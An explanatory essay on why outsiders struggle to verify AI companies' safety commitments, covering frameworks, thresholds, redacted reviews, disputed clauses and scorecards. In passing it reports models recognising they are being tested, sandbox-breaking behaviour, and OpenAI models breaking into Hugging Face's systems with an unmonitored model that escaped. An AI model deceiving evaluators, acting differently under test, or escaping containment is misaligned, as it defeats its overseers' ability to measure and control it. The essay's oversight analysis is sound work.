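# Why it is hard to tell whether AI companies keep their safety commitments

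## What AI companies have promised and what checking a promise requires

A handful of companies build the world's most capable AI models, which the industry calls frontier models. Since 2023, most of these companies have promised to test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into the computers that run a power grid. They have also promised to add protections when a model has these abilities, and to let outsiders check some of the work. Most of these promises are voluntary, and it is hard to tell whether a company keeps them because the models, the test results and the staff who know what happened are all inside the company. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes an information gap between the people who carry out a company's safety policy and almost everyone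 else, including senior managers, the board of directors, governments and the public.

Anthropic makes the Claude models, OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes Gemini. Third-party evaluators are outside organisations that test the companies' models or review their safety claims. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures how much AI systems can do on their own. Apollo Research is an evaluation firm best known for testing whether models deceive their developers. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests frontier models, often before their release.

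### Kinds of commitment

In July 2023 several leading AI companies, including OpenAI, agreed with the White House on eight voluntary commitments, and OpenAI reprinted the text. The companies agreed to red-team their models, which means having people deliberately attack or misuse a system to find its weaknesses. They also agreed to protect the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who steals them can run the model. For each significant new release, the companies would publish a report that included its safety evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. The commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than those already released, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

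The next round of commitments came at a summit in Seoul, and the host governments' text is more specific. The UK government published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed and four more have joined since, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The law firm Freshfields says each company agreed to publish a document naming the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. Anyone can check whether a company has published its document. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these documents, at one point listed seven signatories without one, including Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and NVIDIA. NVIDIA has since published one, and by December 2025 METR counted twelve companies that had.

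Such a document is a safety framework, a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic put the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, into effect on 19 September of that year. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. Most frameworks rest on an if-then rule: if a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability chosen by the company, the company must have stronger safeguards or halt. A safeguard is anything that lowers the risk from a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use or protecting its weights. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model if its abilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if they were above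 one and the stronger safeguards were already in place. Anthropic had also committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. Anthropic has since rewritten that policy. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight.

Executives also make pledges outside any framework. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, third-party evaluators whose staff work inside the company with access to its internal systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) repeats the pledge and writes that work with the evaluators has begun. He also announces there that Anthropic has postponed pre-training its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks (Mathur, *Anthropic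 pushes next AI model to January*). Outsiders cannot see when a training run starts, so unless the embedded evaluators report on it, the public must rely on Amodei's statement about the delay.

### One model's path through a framework

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. How the company applied its biology rules to that model is a fairly typical example of a framework in use.

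The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the world-leading specialists (Anthropic guesses there are hundreds) whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a novel weapon. Companies publish a system card with a model to report its tests and safeguards. In the September *System Card* (2026) for the preceding model, Anthropic judged that model to be past CB-1 but short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty". The open question for the new model was therefore whether it crossed CB-2.

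Anthropic had teams of experts attempt research tasks with help from Mythos 5.2, and graders scored their reports. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the main results from the new system card. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. In a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate the novelty of small variations on existing work. Such results also depend on elicitation, which is testers' effort to bring out a model's full ability, and the teams reported operational problems with the tools around the model. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2. Thezvi agreed,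 but wanted to know what higher number would have changed that conclusion.

Anthropic's policy is to maintain what it calls ASL-3 protections for models past the CB-1 threshold. These include classifiers (separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs), access rules for trusted users, and payments to outsiders who find jailbreaks (tricks that get past the safeguards). According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable's classifiers block most biology research tasks, and an older model, Opus 5, answers instead. METR and the UK AI Security Institute tested the underlying model before release.

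Anthropic released the model in two versions, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable, which has strong safeguards, went to all users. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations doing beneficial work in biomedicine or cybersecurity can apply to use it.

### Compliance, adequacy and truth

Someone who asks whether Anthropic handled a release properly could be asking at least three different questions, and people often answer the wrong one. The first is about compliance, or whether the company did what it said it would do. The second is about adequacy, or whether what it said it would do is enough to keep the risk acceptable. Homewood and colleagues distinguish these two and propose outside reviews of compliance only. The third question is whether the company's claims about risk are true.

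A company can comply fully with an inadequate framework. METR found no capability thresholds in the framework of Cohere, which develops language models for businesses. It lists the threats the framework covers as malicious use, such as malware, and harmful outputs, such as discriminatory results or insecure code. Even if Cohere complied fully, the public would learn nothing about the biological weapons risk from its models.

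Anthropic's policy is a more awkward case because it separates what the company will do from what it thinks the industry should do. If a model crosses CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to more kinds of use. It recommends that developers reach a standard at which even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak a model or steal its weights, but says it cannot commit to that standard unilaterally. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may be right, but Anthropic could still comply with its own plan while falling short of its own recommendation.

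Truth comes apart from compliance just as easily. Since February 2026 Anthropic's policy has required risk reports, in which the company argues, with evidence, how much risk its models pose. It published the first one and gave METR non-public material to review the part on automated research. The claim there was that catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research was very low. In METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* the verdict was: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." So Anthropic kept the promise to publish a report, and failed to make its case in it. (The risk could have been very low all the same; METR was judging the argument.)

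In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August 2026 report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company can therefore be right that the risk is low and still misjudge whether its model has crossed a threshold the company set.

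### Six steps to a judgement of compliance

To establish whether a company kept a promise, someone needs a testable criterion, a measurement, a record, access to the record, an independent judgement, and publication of the result. One of Anthropic's smaller promises illustrates most of these requirements. In February 2026 the company set a goal of having, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers that would match or beat everything the participants in its public bounty programme could find together. This gave it a testable criterion and a deadline. For the measurement, Anthropic compared an automated system with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September. It had promised to write up the comparison in a report, which would be the record. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*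 then declared the goal complete as of 6 October. To confirm the company's own declaration, an outsider would have to read the comparison, form a view and be free to publish it.

A failure early in the sequence undermines the later steps. If the criterion is too vague, even a good auditor can't determine whether a company met it. The White House signatories promised to give "significant attention" to biological and cyber risks in their red-teaming, and it is hard to imagine evidence that would prove a company had given too little.

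Measurement can fail even when the criterion is numerical. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, observed or expected, that is plausibly due in large part to automation. According to thezvi, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and perhaps by as much as 3. If the two figures measure the same thing, the threshold falls within METR's range. METR's estimate referred to an internal model, but the model it had for testing was an early checkpoint (a saved version from one point in training) of the one that became Mythos 5.2. Anthropic wrote in the system card that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold. A day later, it announced in a filing to investors that it had determined the threshold was met, based on what it expects from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points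 out that both statements can be true. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may also distort measurement by changing how the model behaves. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did.

A company's record of what it did is unreliable when nobody there knows what happened. A personal blog post, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reports that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons that it had not noticed earlier. If that is right, an honest employee asked about the safeguard during those months would have given the wrong answer. Records may be thinnest for internal deployment, where a company uses a model itself, often before or without releasing it publicly. Anthropic says it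 will achieve complete logs of its critical AI development work, which suggests that it did not yet have them in July 2026.

An outsider also has to see the record. Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence a reviewer could use into four kinds: structural (organisation charts, published policies), procedural (internal reports), operational (interviews with staff) and technical (monitoring systems, code). A reviewer who gets only the first two can tell whether the paperwork is in order but little else. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a METR review, had roughly this level of access. It was based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the reviewers describe it as "relatively lightweight". An audit, which is an independent check of a company's claims and practices against stated criteria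 using non-public evidence, therefore needs an assurance level, a grade for how much confidence its findings deserve given its access and depth. Companies do have a reason to limit access. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public firms between 2000 and 2020.

A review's independence depends on who controls its conclusions. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review by Jurkovic and colleagues and to remove information from it before publication. It used neither right, and the reviewers write that they changed none of their conclusions. But when a company holds a veto, readers cannot know whether it has blocked another, less favorable review.

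METR's most thorough look inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drew on sensitive internal data and interviews with researchers, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. METR could still state its highest-level conclusions about risk freely. It could also disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers know roughly how much they are taking on trust. In a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. He defended them, saying that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks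 METR is worried about.

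## Commitments worded so that a breach is hard to establish

Even with access to all of an AI company's records, an outsider can check a commitment only if it is worded clearly. The wording is clear enough if it specifies what triggers the commitment, what the company must then do, by when, who is responsible, and what record will show whether it was done. If any of these is missing, someone has to decide it later, and that person usually works for the company.

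Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 2026, has a clause on models used inside the company that could pose risks from misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) or from automated research. If those risks "significantly exceed" those of every model Anthropic has already analysed publicly, the company promises to publish an analysis "within 30 days of determining that we have" such a model.

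| Field | What the clause supplies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Anthropic determines that the risks could be significantly greater | How much is significant, and when Anthropic has to decide |
| Required act | Publish an analysis of the model's risks | How thorough the analysis must be |
| Deadline | 30 days | The starting date, which only Anthropic knows |
| Responsible person | None ("we") | Who makes the determination |
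| Record | The published analysis | Any record of when Anthropic made the determination |

The clause nearly fully specifies only the required act, since anyone can see whether Anthropic has published an analysis. Another part of the policy puts a Responsible Scaling Officer in charge of carrying it out. The deadline is the main problem because the 30 days begin when Anthropic reaches a conclusion, and nothing in the clause obliges it to reach one or to publish the date. To prove a breach, someone would have to show that the company had reached a conclusion and then withheld it past the deadline. Anthropic must explain such internal deployments in its next regular risk report, but it writes that report itself, and the report may come months later.

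Compare a clause in Anthropic's first policy, which required a round of evaluations every three months. When Anthropic reviewed its own record in October 2024, it found that it had finished the latest round three days late. It could find this because the clause had a number and a clock that did not depend on anyone's opinion. (Anthropic also called the definition of the interval ambiguous, and lengthened it to six months.)

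Even when a commitment sets a numerical limit, the company can dispute whether the limit applies. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a case at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, drawing on work by the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI said the threshold didn't apply to a model for coding.

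### Where companies keep their discretion

Most thresholds have no number. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, but OpenAI doesn't define "many". At that level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

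In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level. The framework calls for extra safeguards during development when OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach Critical, and for a halt when a model does reach it, but it has no rule for a model that might have reached it. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold, and stopped many Astra workloads until they could meet a tougher security standard. These steps may have been sensible, but the framework doesn't make clear whether they were the halt OpenAI had promised or a voluntary precaution that fell short of it.

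Google's framework is similarly vague about when the company must test again. Gallagher reports that Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google updated the Deep Think mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that its evaluations of the older model still applied, then added that it had run further ones. Most people would call that increase material, but the framework doesn't set a figure for what counts as material.

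Words such as "sufficient" and "appropriate" make it hard to establish a breach of a commitment on safeguards. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it doesn't give a probability at which the risk becomes small enough. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports the test results behind one such judgement, for a coding model released in February 2026. In 1,375 hours, red-teamers found six universal jailbreaks that defeated one of the main safeguards on every sample request. The UK AI Security Institute built another in about ten hours, and it worked on 78% of a set of forbidden requests when the testers allowed it up to 200 tries. OpenAI still concluded that the risk was sufficiently minimised,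 mainly on the grounds that jailbreaks are hard to find and its monitoring could catch people who used them. That may be right, but readers can't tell from the framework which result would have obliged OpenAI to hold the model back. A blog post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, says of the text in general that it "isn't much of a commitment" without a stated level of assurance.

Some promises also depend on what competitors do. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. The announcement makes this exception easier to check than most clauses.

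Anthropic's equivalent commitment is harder to check. Anthropic promises to delay development if it has a "highly capable" model, meaning one past its threshold for automated AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts until Anthropic can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. An outsider would have to know what Anthropic believed about other companies' unreleased models, which those companies keep secret. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether the commitment applies.

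At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the leaders whom the safety policy binds also make the final decisions under it. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, makes all final deployment decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the leadership appoints its members and can decide without it. A board committee can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, and the officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that OpenAI end its leadership's power to override the advisory group. Clauses like these at least name a responsible person, but if that person may decide either way, neither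 decision can be a breach.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold, but could not rule it out. Within days, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of leaving out safeguards that its own framework required at that level. The group also alleged a breach of California's SB 53, which requires companies to follow their published frameworks.

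The argument depends on one row of a table. In the safeguards column, OpenAI requires protections against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" of a High model, with no further condition. In the neighbouring column, on risks, OpenAI warns that a model able to get around the company's technical controls could compromise the company's ability to track all other risks. That warning begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for a serious cyberattack, without human direction.

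In the system card released with the model, OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that combine High cyber ability with long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, that the model had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests and that internal experts had confirmed this. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked this autonomy and should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the criteria didn't look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same view.

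The wording favours the critics, though it doesn't rule out OpenAI's reading. The text describes the safeguards in that column as "risk-specific", so a safeguard should arguably apply only where its risk exists, and the misalignment risk in that row presupposes autonomy. But in an appendix, OpenAI lists the ways to establish that a model is safe from misalignment, and one is to show that it lacks autonomous capability. That option would be nearly pointless if OpenAI had meant the requirement to cover only autonomous models.

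The appendix also narrows the practical difference between the two readings, because a model without long-range autonomy could pass under either. The burden of proof still differs. Under the critics' reading, OpenAI had to show before large-scale internal use that the model lacked long-range autonomy or that some other protection was good enough. Under its own reading, OpenAI could proceed until it found such autonomy. OpenAI admits in the system card that it has no robust tests or threshold for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies. It therefore probably fell short of the clause if the critics' reading is correct. If its own reading is correct, the clause depends on something the company can't reliably measure.

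The rest of the evidence in the card is mixed. OpenAI wrote that the model's attacks on simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and a US government testing centre saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. But it solved none of the challenges in the security firm Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks. OpenAI was monitoring the model's internal use, but not in real time, and conceded that this monitoring would not have been adequate for the internal report that justifies such safeguards.

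A court could settle the matter if California's Attorney General brought a case, but a representative would not tell Nolan whether there was an investigation. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguard, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI later admitted that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

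### Commitments that change

A company can also rewrite a clause it finds too demanding. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic introduced version 3.0 of its policy, which dropped the commitment to pause training if safeguards fell behind. That commitment had been in the policy since the first version, which PC Gamer quotes. Anthropic also stopped listing in advance the controls needed at each future capability level, a practice it now considers too rigid, and instead asks for a strong argument that the risk is acceptable.

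In return, Anthropic must now publish a risk report every three to six months and maintain a public roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". Outsiders can check whether a report came out on time far more easily than they could have checked whether safety measures were keeping up with training. But a missed report would matter much less than a missed pause, and the remaining pause commitment depends on Anthropic's view of its lead over competitors.

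Anthropic's main reason was its argument against pausing alone. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In the policy, Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while others continue, "has not yet arisen".

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now think no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. Anthropic says it always intended the policy to be a living document. In a comment thread under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant replied to a similar defence that if Anthropic had meant to bind itself only when others did, it could have written that. I think both points are right. The policy allowed amendments, so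 the rewrite probably didn't breach its text. But a promise to pause is only useful if it holds when pausing would hurt the company. Gallagher recalls that two researchers, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient".

Revisions deserve more suspicion when they come just before a release that the old text might have constrained. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against theft of models by sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and that the few employees capable of theft added little to it. This argument is reasonable, and it is not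 public whether Anthropic would have failed the older standard, so the timing alone does not prove that Anthropic made the change to avoid a breach.

The 2026 rewrite also came at an awkward moment. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Under the old policy, crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the most pressing misalignment risks. (It published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, which counts in its favour.)

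Anthropic has since revised that threshold again. Under the July 2026 wording, a model doesn't cross it if AI speeds up research dramatically but other factors slow it down enough to keep overall progress constant. The threshold also determines when Anthropic must get an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report, so a narrower threshold lets Anthropic go longer without one.

The fairest way to judge compliance is against the text in force when the company made its decision, because its staff could follow that text and outsiders could rely on it. OpenAI's clarification would then count for little, because OpenAI published it with the release. For a promise about internal use, the text that should apply is the one in force when that use began, a date companies rarely announce. Whether the company was right to change the text is a separate question, and answering it requires comparing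 the two versions. Anthropic makes this comparison fairly easy by keeping old versions and a changelog online.

The document a company is judged against can matter as much as the date. Gallagher reports that Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to cover its legal duties, but it still based its approach on the Preparedness Framework, which includes practices the law doesn't require. A regulator could therefore find that a company had complied with its legal document even if it had broken a promise in its fuller, voluntary one.

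### The case for loose wording

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, has argued that companies should release imperfect frameworks early and improve them with experience. Nobody could have written a precise framework in 2023, because nobody knew which tests would be informative or which safeguards would work. A company that waited to find out would have had no policy while its models became more dangerous.

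In a review of its first year under its safety policy, Anthropic found that its methods couldn't predict with any confidence the safety margin the original policy specified, which was equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale. It also said that missing a deadline by three days had given its teams time to run better tests. If so, strict compliance would have produced worse evidence. Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexibility.

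Karnofsky's other argument is about incentives. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If crossing a threshold means a ruinous pause, the people who interpret the tests have a strong reason to find that the model hasn't crossed it. Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable calls under this pressure. Still, a strict rule about what follows from a test may lead to a less honest reading of the test, and I take this to be the best reason for looser rules. OpenAI's treatment of GPT-5.3-Codex at least fits the pattern. The company accepted the High rating on the mere possibility that the model had earned it, and it had safeguards against misuse ready. It demanded positive evidence of long-range autonomy, for which its internal safeguards weren't ready. (This is one case, and OpenAI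 may have been right about the model.)

If releasing commitments early and then revising them works as Karnofsky hopes, the wording should become more exact as companies learn, and sometimes it has. In April 2026 Anthropic corrected its definition of a doubling in AI progress after readers pointed out that it could also mean a doubling in researchers' productivity. But Anthropic had to revise the same threshold again in July, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". OpenAI's disputed sentence stood for almost ten months. In the document that accompanied the first model to which the clause could apply, OpenAI says it noticed the ambiguity only "recently".

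Most of the larger revisions have replaced specific commitments with general ones. In 2024 Anthropic replaced fixed test procedures with broader requirements, and it could cite experience as a reason. Anthropic says it dropped the pause in 2026 because of what other companies might do, which is a different kind of reason. Karnofsky's case for iteration justifies a vague first draft and many later corrections, but it is a much weaker defence of loosening a clause just as it is about to become hard to follow.

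Anthropic's current policy allows it to publish a new version on the day it takes effect, so outsiders could learn of a weaker rule at the same time as a release that depends on it. A fixed notice period for any change that loosens a commitment would give others time to object before the release, and the company could still revise its policy as it learns from experience.

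## Scoring companies from public documents

Several groups have tried to judge AI companies' safety practices using only what the companies publish. They compare this material with a list of criteria and combine the results into a percentage or a letter grade. The score depends heavily on which criteria the graders choose, how much evidence they require for a point, how much each criterion counts, and what they do when a company has published nothing.

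Three recent assessments made these choices differently. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the conduct of 16 companies that signed the White House commitments, using only what the companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), produced at SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, scored the text of 12 safety frameworks and excluded system cards and research papers. For the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on published policies, test results, news reports and survey answers.

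### Choosing the criteria

The White House commitments are too vague to grade directly, so Wang and colleagues split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording, and wrote a test for each. One commitment, for example, was to "empowering trust and safety teams". To get the point, a company had to name such a team and have documents indicating that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. OpenAI and Anthropic did not, though neither had promised to publish how it runs such a team.

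For the vaguest promises, the graders gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that worked against the promise. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Stelling and colleagues took their 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored how adequate each company's framework was, not whether the company followed it, so a company that broke every promise in a good framework would still score well. One criterion is whether the framework states the maximum risk the company will accept, such as a number of deaths from a biological attack or an amount of economic damage from a cyberattack. Every company scored below 25% on setting such limits. The graders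 knowingly chose a standard beyond current practice, because regulators and investors may hold AI companies to the same expectations as other dangerous industries. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) had earlier proposed seven broad criteria, graded from A to F. Stelling and colleagues object that a criterion like "robustness" doesn't specify which practices would satisfy it.

The Future of Life Institute scores companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. A few concern promises, such as whether a company has kept the Seoul commitments. Others have nothing to do with promises, such as one on military use of the company's models and one on whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is scientific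 consensus that it is safe. A company could keep every promise and still lose marks on these, so the overall grade doesn't measure compliance.

### Grading and agreement between graders

In the White House study, two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, which Wang and colleagues call substantial, though two people answering yes-or-no questions at random would agree about half the time. The whole team then settled the other 117 by discussion. The main causes of disagreement included ambiguous wording in the commitments and differences in how much detail the companies published.

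On average, the two graders disagreed about seven of each company's 30 indicators, while only five indicators separate OpenAI, in first place, from Amazon and Meta, in joint fifth. The disagreements probably cancelled out to some extent, and discussing them may have produced better answers than either grader had alone. Still, a second team could easily have put the top six in a different order.

Stelling and colleagues scored each framework on a seven-step scale. A framework got 0% on a criterion it didn't mention, 25% if it partly addressed it, 50% if it addressed it moderately well and 100% if its treatment was exemplary. Statements that a company "may consider" something scored lower than firm commitments. One researcher scored three of the four parts of the assessment and another scored the fourth, then two more reviewed all the scores for consistency. Their description of the method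 doesn't include a rate of agreement, and a high rate would have meant less than in the White House study because the reviewers worked from existing scores. They acknowledge that reasonable people might disagree over whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%. To compensate, they published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores so that readers can check them.

They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. It would have been better for someone else to grade that framework, though the score may well be deserved, since people who know the criteria are likely to write a framework that meets them.

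Much less is known about how closely graders agree in the AI Safety Index. The experts graded only the domains that matched their expertise, and the Future of Life Institute averaged their grades. It keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a C means that everyone gave a C or that half the panel gave a B and the other half a D. The report describes one disagreement, about companies with little public information on whistleblowing. Some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that there were no reports of retaliation there either.

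### Weighting

Giving every indicator the same weight makes a commitment count for more if graders happen to split it into more indicators. In the White House study, public reporting has seven indicators and protecting model weights has three, so reporting counts for more than twice as much. Eight of the companies don't make image or audio models and so had nothing to watermark, but they received full marks on the four watermarking indicators, which added 13 percentage points to their totals.

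Stelling and colleagues gave equal weight to the four parts of their assessment: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment (such as safeguards) and governance. Within each part, they weighted the criteria by how important they judged them to be. Some companies' scores are so close that different weights could reverse their order. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 34% to 33% overall, mostly because of its governance score. Without governance, OpenAI would lead by 33% to 29%. Meta is one point ahead of Google DeepMind, but would be one point behind if risk treatment counted double.

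In the AI Safety Index, each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator within a domain, and the overall grade is the average of the six domain scores. Experts can therefore discount an indicator they think is uninformative, but two experts can also reach different grades from the same evidence even if they agree on all the facts.

### The same companies side by side

Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta appear in all three exercises. The table also includes five companies that appear in two. The expert grades come from the AI Safety Index, and a dash means the graders did not assess the company.

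| Company | White House commitments, conduct | Safety framework, content | Expert grade, overall | Expert grade, frameworks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C (2.28) | C+ |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ (2.66) | B- |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C (2.01) | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | – | – |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ (1.32) | C- |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | – | – |
| NVIDIA | 50% | 16% | – | – |
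| Cohere | 43% | 8% | – | – |
| xAI | – | 16% | F (0.65) | D |

Companies in the White House study scored 53% on average, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. They did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The body of the paper gives 22.9%, but its counts fit the 17% in the abstract.) The median score among the 12 frameworks was 18%, and a company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored only 54%. In the AI Safety Index, no company scored above a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

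OpenAI's scores of 83% and 33% are compatible because they measure different things. The 83% reflects whether the company had documented some action on a promise, with graders accepting what they considered a minimum standard. The 33% reflects how its framework compares with an ideal drawn from industries that have had decades to develop their methods. Neither percentage means much without the criteria and the other companies' scores.

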